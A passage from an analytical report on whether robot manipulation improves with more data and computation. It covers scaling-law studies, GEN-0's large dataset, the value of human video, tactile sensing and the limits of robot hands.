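| Weights in the network | 0.172 | 34 | 56 times |
| Training computation | 0.105 | 24, all from one paper | 736 times |

The figure for computation is poor evidence about what large-scale computation can do, even though it seems to count heavily against the idea that processors alone will be enough. It comes from one paper, in which the extra computation went into more passes over the same data and the largest run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, thousands of times less than π0.5. The figure is fair evidence that repeating the data helps little.

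The best success rates across the experiments averaged 67 per cent. With the median exponent for data and no floor on the failure rate, cutting failures from 33 per cent to 1 per cent would take about ten million times as many demonstrations, or about 115,000 times as many with an exponent of 0.3.

These exponents are rough. Most experiments covered only about a tenfold range of data, and a curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass close to three points whether or not the scaling law is true. Sartor and Thompson also restricted their averages to exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes any experiment where more data made the robot worse. The difference between familiar and new tasks is harder to dismiss, and it matters because general physical intelligence depends mostly on performance on new tasks. The mean exponent was 0.389 for tasks like those in training and 0.155 for new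 ones, so halving the error takes about 6 times as much data for familiar tasks and almost 90 times as much for new ones.

Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robots improve with scale notably faster than language models do. Compound, an investment firm with stakes in companies that build world models, reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Fickleness of Scaling Laws*, an essay that draws on nearly 80 papers. It puts the gain from a tenfold larger model at 32 per cent for language and images and 15 per cent for robotics, biology and world models. The two probably disagree because the measures differ. A language model's error measures how badly it predicts the next word, while a robot's error rate here is the share of tasks it fails, and nobody has shown that halving one is comparable to halving the other.

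### More places or more repetitions

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence because they change one thing while keeping the robot, task and training method the same. The most thorough study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu et al., 2025), is based on over 40,000 recorded demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

In one of their tasks, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and sets the bottle down on a red coaster. In another, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forwards. The team recorded demonstrations of each task in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in every place, and trained policies on various subsets. It then tested the policies in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave up to three points for each step, and the team chose the policy for each attempt at random to reduce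 the influence of the testers' expectations on the scores.

Adding places and objects steadily improved the policy's score. The gap between that score and a perfect one shrank roughly as a power law, with an exponent of 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for the mouse task, so tripling the number of places roughly halved the gap. Adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. The score levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, or 400 with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. Four people used these findings to collect data for two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. The resulting policies succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts in places that were not in the training data.

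That is encouraging, and takes much less data than the averages in the meta-analysis would suggest. But each policy does only one task. The mouse policy can handle a new mouse on a new desk, but it can't fold a towel unless somebody trains it to. The last few per cent of performance also take far more data. Lin and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take demonstrations from 1,191 places. The same calculation for pouring water gives about 3,200 places, or 160,000 demonstrations at 50 per place. The team hasn't tested these forecasts, which assume that the error has no floor. It didn't think six measurements per curve were enough to justify fitting one.

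The policies in this experiment depended heavily on earlier computation, because they used a vision network already trained on ordinary images. The pouring policy scored 0.90 with the pretrained network, but 0.03 when the same network started from random weights and was trained on the same demonstrations. Enlarging the vision network through three sizes raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90, but enlarging the part that generates movements did not help.

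### The price of precision

Fifty demonstrations per place are enough for pouring water, which forgives an error of several millimetres. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how the number changes when a task forgives less. They worked entirely in simulation, where they could vary the tolerance at will. In their main task, an arm inserts a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance of between 4 and 10 millimetres. They trained more than 100 policies and fitted the curve

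log *N* = *m* ÷ (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *N* is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, *P* is the clearance, and *m*, *n* and *c* are fitted constants. As the clearance approaches *c*, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the number of demonstrations. For the peg, *c* was 2.35 millimetres. The table works out the team's curve for two success rates, with logarithms to base 2, which make its constants agree with its other fits.

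| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations, since a typical training set in the study had between 200 and 2,000 demonstrations. Even so, collecting 29 million demonstrations of one insertion task seems impractical.

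The limit depends on the robot's cameras and its training demonstrations. Without the camera on the arm's wrist, *c* rose from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. With different demonstrations, it fell to 1.27. The original demonstrations came from a program that paused twice at the mouth of the hole to realign the peg. It rarely failed, but its corrections made the policies harder to train, because nearly identical images were followed by different movements. A program that pushed the peg straight in succeeded only about half the time at 5 millimetres, but its successful attempts made better training data.

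So a better view of the hole helped more than a great many extra demonstrations could have. This is only weak evidence against the claim that computing power is enough, since a wrist camera is cheap and any engineer can fit one. Network size also mattered. In a task where the arm rolls a ball to a distant target, a small network showed no clear improvement with more data, while a larger one followed the scaling curve almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues have not repeated any of these experiments on a real robot.

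### GEN-0 and 270,000 hours

Academic experiments use little data compared with what companies now collect. In November 2025, Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a family of models trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. These figures come from a company blog post that has not been peer reviewed.

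The company's main finding is a scaling law of the form (*D*c ÷ *D*)^α. It trained models on different amounts of this general data, then gave each the same narrower training on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. On every set, models that had seen more of the general data predicted the demonstrators' movements better. A customer could in principle use such a scaling law to decide whether to buy more of the general data or more demonstrations of its own job.

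GEN-0's 1-billion-weight models stalled, while the larger ones kept improving, on a long task that the company had withheld from training. The company compares the stalling to an effect researchers had seen in language models with only about 10 million weights. It suggests that physical skill has a higher computation threshold than language, and cites Moravec's paradox in support. This is the best evidence in the post for people who stress computing power, because it implies that a small network fails to learn from data that a larger one could use. But it is only one comparison by one company, and the smaller models might have kept improving with other training settings.

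Generalist AI then tested whether the gains carried over to real robots, without telling the evaluators which model was controlling the robot. When models received only 5.6 hours of demonstrations for the job, those with more general training completed more tasks. The highest success rates, up to 99 per cent in some cases, came from combining all the general data with more than 550 hours of demonstrations for the job, or about 69 eight-hour working days. A person new to the job would need far less practice, so the 99 per cent is better evidence of what heavy preparation can achieve than of generality.

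The post also compares training speed with collection speed, which is rare. The company's system could train on 6.85 years of recordings a day, so one pass through the whole collection would take four and a half days. Collecting that much at 10,000 hours a week would take 27 weeks.

### Why a better prediction may not finish the task

Many of these curves plot prediction error, which is how far the policy's movements are from a demonstrator's. Computers can measure it in minutes without moving a robot, but it doesn't directly measure what customers care about, which is whether the robot completes a task such as putting a mug in the sink.

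A policy with a lower average error can succeed less often, partly because a few movements decide the outcome. Suppose a policy makes 500 movements to pick up a mug and is 2 millimetres off in all of them, so its average squared error is 4. A second policy is 1 millimetre off in the first 490 movements and 6 millimetres off in the last ten, as the fingers close, so its average squared error is only 1.7. But if the fingers miss the handle whenever they are more than 5 millimetres off, only the first policy picks up the mug.

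Another reason is that several movements may be equally good, so a policy that steers left around a bottle gets a large error if the demonstrator went right. Errors also compound when the robot is acting, but not in the test, which uses only situations from the demonstrations.

Lin and colleagues found that lower prediction error often didn't mean better performance on the real robot, so they scored every trial by hand. Xu and colleagues found the same in simulation. *Physical AI* cites an earlier study, robomimic, in which the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse than the version that completed the most tasks.

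Generalist AI adds a second measure, which penalises a policy less if its error comes from spreading its predictions over several possible movements. When the company trained a model on two types of data from one supplier, the model's prediction error on dexterous tasks was 3 per cent higher than with either type alone, but its score on the second measure improved. The company thinks such models may be better suited to later training by trial and error.

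Prediction error is still useful. GEN-0's results in blind trials improved as its prediction error fell, and a model that predicts much better after a thousandfold increase in training data is very likely a better model. But prediction error is unreliable for choosing between two similar policies, or for estimating how many more attempts will succeed after a 10 per cent drop in error. A company therefore can't use a scaling law for prediction error to work out how much data it needs for a robot that succeeds 99 times in 100.

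### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known figure for the shortage of robot data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in Science Robotics, he compared robot training data with the internet text and images used to train other models. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view that text and those images. Someone reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would read about 13 trillion words in that time. He estimated that the largest collections of teleoperated robot data amounted to about one year.

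With GEN-0's 31 years of training data, the ratio falls to about 3,200, although Generalist AI recorded some of that data with devices other than robots. At 10,000 hours of new recordings a week, reaching 100,000 years of data would take roughly 1,700 years.

Goldberg's figure measures how much text and imagery the large models used, not how much experience a robot needs. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling objects. A robot may need less data, because it can start from a network that already recognises mugs and understands instructions, as Lin and colleagues' pouring policy did for vision. It may also need more, because robot data can be much more repetitive than text, as when a robot spends a week packing identical boxes.

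The gap is also less daunting when measured in money than in years. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldberg's remark that eight hours of a worker's time produce only eight hours of data. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would cost about $17.5 billion, or one and a half times what venture capitalists invested in humanoid start-ups in the first eleven months of 2026. Equipment, checking and storage would add a lot, but the cautious reading of the claim allows for such an expense. Variety is a harder problem, because hundreds of thousands of people working in robot training centres would mostly record the insides of those centres.

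### What an hour of experience costs

Data collection methods differ in cost mainly because only some need a robot. *Physical AI* gathers the published figures in this table. The figures come from different tasks and teams, so only the rates for teleoperation and the head-worn camera, which come from a single study, are directly comparable.

| Method | Equipment | Reported speed | What the recordings lack |
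|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About $20,000 for a two-armed system, robots included | 135 demonstrations an hour | Natural movement, because of delay and a limited sense of force |
| Exoskeleton that matches the robot's arms | About $600 for two arms | 5.7 seconds per task, against 17.3 with teleoperation | Full feedback of forces to the wearer |
| Handheld gripper | A few hundred dollars | 1,400 demonstrations in 12 person-hours | The angles of the robot's arm, and usually forces |
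| Head-worn camera | A camera or glasses | 1,400 demonstrations an hour | Robot commands, forces and the shape of a robot's hand |
| Simulation | Computers | The equivalent of 6,500 hours in 11 hours | Real contact |

Teleoperation gives the most faithful data, since the robot's own motors and cameras produce it, but gathering it is slow. For the DROID dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 76,000 attempts, or about 350 hours. With a handheld gripper, a person carries the robot's fingers around and uses them directly, so the recording transfers well to a robot with the same fingers. However, it doesn't show whether the robot's arm could have reached the same places.

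The figure for simulation in the table comes from NVIDIA's GR00T N1, whose developers generated 780,000 simulated attempts in 11 hours, nearly 600 times as fast as people could have demonstrated them. In another study that *Physical AI* cites, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples did as well as 200 real ones, so each real example was worth fewer than eight simulated ones. At that ratio, simulation would still produce equally useful data much faster than people could. But the ratio comes from four tasks with carefully matched simulations, and simulated data has so far worked best where shape and position decide the outcome. For satin and foam, where the physics engines were very inaccurate, it may take many more simulated examples to match each real one.

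Robots can also practise on their own if they can tell when they have succeeded. Grasping is well suited to this because a robot can check whether its gripper has closed on something. Google's QT-Opt learned from more than 580,000 grasp attempts and then picked up unfamiliar objects 96 per cent of the time. Judging whether a shirt is folded acceptably is harder for a robot, so a person or another model has to label the result.

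In a September 2025 talk, *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to build robots good enough for businesses to buy, so that sales pay for the data the robots collect at work. He is chief scientist of two companies, Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics, so he has a stake in this approach. Karl Pertsch, who helped to organise two of the largest public robot datasets, makes a similar argument in Davison's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. He expects the cost of robot data to fall quickly once robots earn money. But the first useful robots will do narrow jobs, such as sorting parcels, and most of their data will be about those jobs.

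Companies can get more out of the demonstrations they already have by selecting them carefully. *Physical AI* describes a method called CUPID, which estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the trained policy. On a simulated benchmark, training on the best third of the demonstrations matched leading results. Scaling curves are also harder to interpret because some of the benefit of a larger collection may come from diluting bad examples.

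### Human video against robot data

Video of people at work is the only recorded source of training data that approaches internet scale. The Egocentric-100K dataset holds about 100,000 hours from some 14,000 factory workers who wore head-mounted cameras, and HumanNet contains a million hours collected from the web. Publicly available robot data totals about 20,000 hours. But a video shows what a hand did, not the motor commands that would make a robot do the same.

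In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of teleoperated robot data. Software estimated the position of the hands in the video and converted it into movements of a robot gripper. The team then trained both models on 100 robot demonstrations of each of 15 tasks, and measured their prediction error on new recordings of those tasks and on 25 tasks that neither model had practised.

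| Pretraining data | Error on the 15 practised tasks | Error on the 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On practised tasks the two sources were almost equal. On new tasks, the model trained on video of people had about 20 per cent lower error. Its error kept falling as the team added video, whereas adding robot data made no consistent difference. This is probably because the video was more varied. A hundred hours of it contained about 45,000 separate actions in homes, kitchens and workshops, while a hundred hours of robot data contained about 8,000, mostly recorded in laboratories with long pauses. The result reflects how people have collected robot data so far more than any inherent limit of such data. Data from robots in a thousand different kitchens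 might have worked much better.

The trials on a real robot are less informative than they look, because they compare the model trained on human video with one that had no pretraining on human or robot movements. The first model succeeded in 92.5 per cent of attempts with familiar objects and 90 per cent with new ones, against 40 per cent and zero for the second. The abstract places these gains, and a 24 per cent reduction in error, directly after a comparison with robot data, which makes them easy to misread. The team has not reported how the model trained on robot data performs on the physical robot, and prediction error is a weak substitute for that result.

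Increasing the video from 100 to 5,000 hours lowered the error on new tasks by 13 per cent. If the trend continued, a further 200-fold increase, to a million hours, would lower it by about another 20 per cent. That gain is worthwhile when the video is nearly free, but it would not make a clumsy robot skilful.

Human video and robot data probably work best together. Compound's essay describes an experiment by Physical Intelligence in which adding human video as much as doubled performance on tasks missing from the robot data. The benefit depended on earlier training. With more of it, models went from processing a human hand and a robot gripper as unrelated things to processing them similarly. If that result holds up, robot data makes human video more valuable, and companies still need some robot data, which is more expensive. Pertsch likewise says that human data is "not a silver bullet" because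 robots still have to learn the fine details of their own control. Human video also almost never records touch.

### Whether robotics is "no longer limited by data"

Generalist AI titled one section of its GEN-0 post "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". A year later, people at other companies still said the opposite. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse robot maker Dexory, told Lichtenberg that physical AI lags far behind chatbots because the industry doesn't have enough data to train it. Ali Agha of Field AI had said in July 2026 that robotics would never have an internet-sized store of data. Ben Levin of Scale AI, which supplies training data, told Davison that no single robotics company can generate enough data, although his own company had collected more than 100,000 hours in a year.

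Like Field AI, the other companies have a commercial interest. Generalist AI needs investors to believe its data collection is large enough to matter, and Dexory and Scale AI sell data.

They also mean different things by data. Dexory's robots move along warehouse aisles and record where each pallet is. Andrei Danescu, its chief executive, wants them to take the same measurements every day for months, so that a model can learn how an operation changes. Those measurements would be nearly useless for teaching a hand to hold a glass, and GEN-0's recordings of people peeling potatoes would be nearly useless for tracking pallets, so one kind of data can be scarce while the other is plentiful.

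Agha disagrees more directly with Generalist AI, since both are talking about what it takes to build a general robot. Their statements can still both be true. Generalist AI has enough data to train a model with 7 billion weights without the model stalling, and it can get more every week, so a lack of data no longer stops it from scaling up. But its central result is that error keeps falling as data grows, which means robotics is still limited by data in the sense that more would help.

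The benefit of more data depends on the scaling exponent. At Sartor and Thompson's median of 0.217, doubling the data cuts the error by 14 per cent. Generalist AI could double its 270,000 hours of data in about six months at the rate it reported. At that rate, the next doubling would take a year and the one after that two years, so the company has to keep speeding up its collection to improve at a constant pace.

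## Touch, hands and the rest of the body

Most of the recordings that robot makers collect show how a hand moved but not what it felt. If physical skill depends on touch, more of these recordings may not be enough, however much computing goes into learning from them. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay of September 2025, gives the fullest version of this objection. His targets are Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on video of people at work. (Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots.) He argues roughly as follows:

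1. Learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already found good ways to capture and prepare those signals.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to capture, store and replay touch.
4. Training on video will therefore not produce dexterity.

### Whether touch needs its own engineering

Speech recognition software usually cuts the microphone signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands before learning from it. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out how far they could compress a voice before the listener lost the words. Image recognition advanced rapidly with networks that apply the same small detectors all over a picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive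 text as word pieces from a standard set of about 50,000, and people invented writing to convey language to others who were somewhere else. In each case, people could already understand the recorded signal, so it had to contain the necessary information, but a video of someone's hands might not.

This history shows that preparation helped, but touch may not need decades of its own. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) turned the readings of two pressure pads into small greyscale images and fed them to a network already trained on ordinary photographs. The robot's success rate rose on most tasks, so engineers can borrow some of the preparation from vision.

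The choice of pretrained touch network still matters. In *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a policy with only cameras averaged 39.6 per cent on four tasks, and adding touch without a pretrained network raised this to 54.2. Policies with pretrained touch networks averaged from 47.9 to 67.4 per cent, so the worst of them did less well than the policy that used touch without pretraining.

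### How much dexterity depends on touch

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, and others to the faint vibration of an object that is starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

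She does light the match, however, even though she has had no practice at working without feeling. The videos show that touch matters to someone who learned with it, but they don't show that a machine can't learn without it. A reader of the essay made a similar point, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that this woman's dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one.

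His colleague Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges that he expected to be hard for robots without touch. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a robot from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including spreading peanut butter and using a key. It had simple grippers and no force sensors. The policy could judge force from the images of a camera near the fingers, which showed how far their rubber bent and how much the bread flattened under the knife. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. Brooks had endorsed Holson's earlier estimate that robots trained from demonstrations were precise only to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is too imprecise to put a key in a lock.

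*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own account, reports an average success rate of 52 per cent, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks. The company also made the key task easier by having its robot pick up the key from a table. In Holson's version, as IEEE Spectrum describes it, someone drops a ring with at least two keys into the robot's hand, and the robot has to get the correct one into position without putting the keys down.

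### Policies with and without touch

Yang, Tangri and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute measured how much touch helps a single robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. They trained a separate policy for each combination of sensors, using the same 200 or so successful demonstrations per task. Every combination included cameras overlooking the scene. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts for each combination.

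| Task | Scene cameras only | With a wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Put a plug into a socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than a wrist camera on all three tasks, although the difference on the plug task could be due to chance. Touch made no difference to placing a rigid block in a box, which succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts either way. The team used only one type of sensor and trained each policy once. The policies were also small and had no earlier training on robots, so a stronger policy might have made better use of the cameras.

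*TacClaw-Infinity* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added touch to a stronger policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and tested it on three robots. The average success rate rose from 50 to 74 per cent. The rate for stacking cups hardly improved (86 to 91 per cent), but the rate for sorting bottles, which requires the robot to work out a bottle's state by gripping it, rose from 43 to 88 per cent. The rate for wiping a vase rose from 21 to 43 per cent, so the robots still failed more than half the time. Several members of the team work for Daimon Robotics, which makes touch sensors.

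A robot may need touch more in training than at work. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with cameras and touch, then trained a second, with only cameras, to produce the same movements and similar internal calculations. On four real tasks, the policy with touch succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts, the one that learned from it in 73 per cent, and an ordinary camera-only policy in 50 per cent. The images must therefore have contained much of the necessary information, which the ordinary policy had not learned to use from its 50 demonstrations per task. But training the better camera-only policy still required recordings of touch, and the method can't help when the camera has no useful view, as inside a bag. Even with touch, the robot inserted a USB plug in only 5 of 20 attempts.

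### Recording touch

Brooks's third premise was nearly true when he wrote it, but is becoming less so. Zhu and colleagues placed 200 handheld grippers with touch sensors in more than 50 locations and collected over 10,000 hours of recordings. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes another 4,983 hours, two-thirds from people wearing sensor gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands. *Spark-0* (2026) adds 1,000 hours and *TouchScale* (2026) adds 500. The total is about 16,500 hours, or 6 per cent of the 270,000 hours of manipulation data that Generalist AI reported for GEN-0.

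These recordings are harder to combine than video. Any ordinary camera produces a grid of colours, but one touch sensor may measure electrical resistance, another the movement of a small magnet and a third the shape of a soft pad. A July 2026 survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, found that touch was still not a standard part of robot datasets and that its formats were inconsistent. *TouchScale* tested how well a model could predict where contact occurred with an unfamiliar sensor. Training on the full 500 hours raised the overlap between predicted and actual contact from 0.134 to 0.383, where 1 would be perfect. The same data raised a robot's success rate on four tasks from 22.5 to 57.5 per cent.

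The person demonstrating must also be able to feel the object. Zhu and colleagues had nine blindfolded people close a gripper on a force gauge until they noticed contact. On average, they noticed it at 12 grams-force with the team's own gripper, 50 with a common trigger-operated one, and 204, about the weight of an apple, with a finger-loop design. Someone using the finger-loop gripper can't deliberately demonstrate a light grip on a raspberry.

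Robots may not need a touch dataset on the scale of the internet. In *SimpleTouch* (2026), a policy averaged 77.5 per cent on six simulated tasks after only 50 demonstrations of each. The policy had no earlier training on touch, but it relied on a separate network that had already learned to interpret touch readings.

Computing can also generate training examples. *ViTacWorld* (2026) describes a model that generates both video and touch readings of a robot at work. Training on two rounds of generated examples raised a real robot's average success rate from 43 to 79.5 per cent, a gain of 36.5 points. But a camera-only policy trained on the same examples gained 34.5 points, so the generated touch readings contributed little of the improvement.

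Brooks's conclusion is strongest as a narrow criticism of Figure and Tesla. Physical Intelligence's robot learned its chores from teleoperated demonstrations, not from video of people, so its success isn't evidence that such video is enough. The broader idea that robots can't do fine work until they have a sense of touch seems wrong for many tasks, though it is probably right for finding things in a bag.

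### What a robot hand has to combine

The Economist reported in December 2026 (republished by the Hindustan Times) that the top robot hands match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. Three months earlier, Newman (2026) had written in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that no robot hand comes close to the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

The Economist and Newman disagree less than it seems. The Economist's article also quotes Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, as saying that robot hands can't match human ones for sensitivity. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Newman accepts that some robot hands can move in 27 independent ways, compared with about two dozen for a human hand, so The Economist's claim is plausible if dexterity means range of movement. Newman's standard is more relevant to general physical intelligence,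 because ordinary tasks need several of these qualities at once. Using a spray bottle, for example, requires a finger that can move separately from the others and is strong enough to pull the trigger.

The qualities compete for space. Each additional joint needs a motor or a cable, and the more motors a hand contains, the smaller and weaker they have to be. Sensors in the fingertips need wires that bend whenever the finger does. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its robots' wires to survive at least 20 million bends, or nearly four years of work at one bend every two seconds, eight hours a day.

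Sensors have the same problem. GelSight fingers contain a camera that films a soft skin from the inside. Their inventor told MIT that they detect much finer detail than human fingers, but that the optics limit their size and shape. A simpler fingertip module, which the Belgian company Melexis launched in November 2026, measures up to 15 newtons of pressing force and 4 newtons of sideways force, according to ETN's *Melexis tuo tuntoaistin robotin sormenpäähän*. By measuring both, a hand can detect the start of a slip and tighten its grip without needing the coefficient of friction in advance. But two of these fingertips can lift only about 800 grams between them before the sideways force exceeds what they can measure. The smallest change the module typically detects is 0.2 newtons, or about 20 grams-force.

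Durability is the hardest quality to judge from a demonstration. Newman says some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but that none of these withstand heavy use. EE World's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?* adds that wear makes sensors lose their calibration and can cause short circuits. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Most factories use two parallel fingers or suction cups instead.

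### Bodies that replace computation

A well-designed body can also reduce the amount of computing a robot needs. Some two-legged machines walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, the foot lands, and the body tips over it into the next step. Each landing loses some energy, which the machine regains by moving downhill. A 10-kilogram walker taking 40-centimetre steps down a three-degree slope gains about 2 joules per step. If it goes slightly too fast, it loses more than that at each landing and slows down, so a good design corrects small disturbances by itself. But these machines can't climb stairs or choose where to go.

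People walk partly by storing energy in their tendons and reusing it on the next step. Most current humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors. Brooks regards this as a defect, but a commenter on his essay, apparently one of the makers of the humanoid Digit, said that early versions of that robot had fibreglass springs and that control later improved enough for motors to imitate them, so in that case computing replaced a mechanism.

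Soft fingers reduce the need for precision. Suppose a gripper closes 2 millimetres too far on an egg. If its fingers resist with 10 newtons per millimetre, it squeezes the egg with an extra 20 newtons and probably breaks it. If they resist with half a newton per millimetre, the extra force is only 1 newton. Soft fingers also bend visibly under force, while a rigid steel finger would barely bend, which is how Physical Intelligence's policy could judge force from a camera image. But soft fingers also give way when the robot has to turn a stiff key. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) reports that some soft hands now use inflatable textile parts rated for millions of cycles, so soft hands need not wear out quickly.

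### Whether bodies improve as fast as chips

Robot bodies have become much cheaper. Righetti's laboratory has a humanoid from the mid-2000s that cost about $1 million, and The Economist's article puts the price of an equivalent Chinese machine today at around $50,000, a twentyfold fall in twenty years. Over the same period, the usual rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years implies a thousandfold increase.

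Recent price falls have been faster. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect a shift towards smaller models, but robot makers also benefit from drones, which created a market for small, strong motors, and from electric cars, which led to better batteries. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that robots might eventually become about four times cheaper, because they are perhaps four times as large as they need to be. Unitree's average price fell 3.6-fold in two years, so Brooks probably underestimated how much prices could fall.

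His reasoning still holds for physical work. Engineers can keep shrinking the circuit that adds two numbers, but lifting a 10-kilogram box by one metre will always take at least 98 joules. A larger battery provides more energy but adds weight the robot has to carry.

Falls are another physical limit. Doubling a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks concludes that moving it takes eight times the energy. A simple fall releases 16 times the energy, because the robot also falls from twice the height. For example, a 15-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops half a metre releases about 74 joules, while a 120-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops a full metre releases about 1,180. Better control can make falls rarer, but it doesn't reduce the robot's mass, and a fall of that size can damage the robot and injure anyone nearby.

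### A human mind behind the same hands

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence believe that poor intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robots back, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Teleoperation can test this. If a person can do a task by operating the robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that task, and a policy that fails at it needs better control or sensing.

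The Toyota experiment allows a rough comparison of this kind, because the team counted how many of its recorded demonstrations succeeded. People succeeded in 202 of 231 demonstrations with the plug (87 per cent), while the best policy succeeded in 50 per cent of its attempts with the same arm and gripper. For wiping the whiteboard, the figures were 95 and 72 per cent. For taking the marker out of the bag, they were 86 per cent for people and 82 per cent for the policy with touch. The comparison isn't exact, since the people could use their own eyes and may have worked under easier conditions. But much of the gap for the plug is probably due to control, which more training and computation could improve.

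Physical Intelligence's chores also indicate that a simple gripper can do far more than most policies have so far achieved with it, since people had to perform each chore through the robot to provide the demonstrations. However, a high success rate in teleoperation doesn't show that the gripper would last for years or could work at human speed.

When someone teleoperating a robot hand fails at a task, the hand may be inadequate, or the operator may be unable to feel the object or control the fingers separately. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT reduced this ambiguity by attaching a robot hand rigidly to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel resistance at the joints. If people still can't do a task with a device like this, the robot hand is more likely to be the cause.

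Better control can therefore make up for much missing hardware, as the camera-only robots show, but not for a hand of the wrong shape. Physical Intelligence's robot was physically incapable of two of Holson's hardest challenges. It could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules didn't allow, and its gripper was too wide to reach inside a shirt sleeve. The company said it should fix the gripper in its next hardware revision.

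## New tasks, long tasks and learning on the job

Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of Holson's chores. At nine hours each, 10,000 different chores would take 90,000 hours, a third of the data used to train GEN-0. Demonstrating every common household task separately would be expensive but not absurd. It still wouldn't produce general physical intelligence, because that includes any task an adult can learn quickly, and nobody can record demonstrations for tasks they haven't foreseen.

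Suppose a robot has learned to load mugs into a dishwasher. Its owner may buy a mug with an odd handle, move house, or replace the robot's arms with longer ones. The owner may also ask it to clean the dishwasher's filter, or to clear up after a dinner for twelve. A robot that can load the odd mug may be unable to clean the filter, so a company's claim that its robot generalises means little unless the company says what was new to the robot.

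### New objects and new rooms

Good policies seem to have the least trouble with unfamiliar objects. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.5 could put specified objects in a drawer when they were unlike those in its training data, and it succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts. When the company left images and text from the web out of the training, the rate fell to 74 per cent. Leaving out either of two sets of recordings from other robots lowered the rate more, to 49 per cent for one set and 31 per cent for the other.

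Robots used in workplaces can have a much narrower range of skills. In May 2026, a journalist from Understanding AI visited a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse where a Galbot robot removed boxes from shelves and dropped them into a chute. It took about 40 seconds per box, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked.

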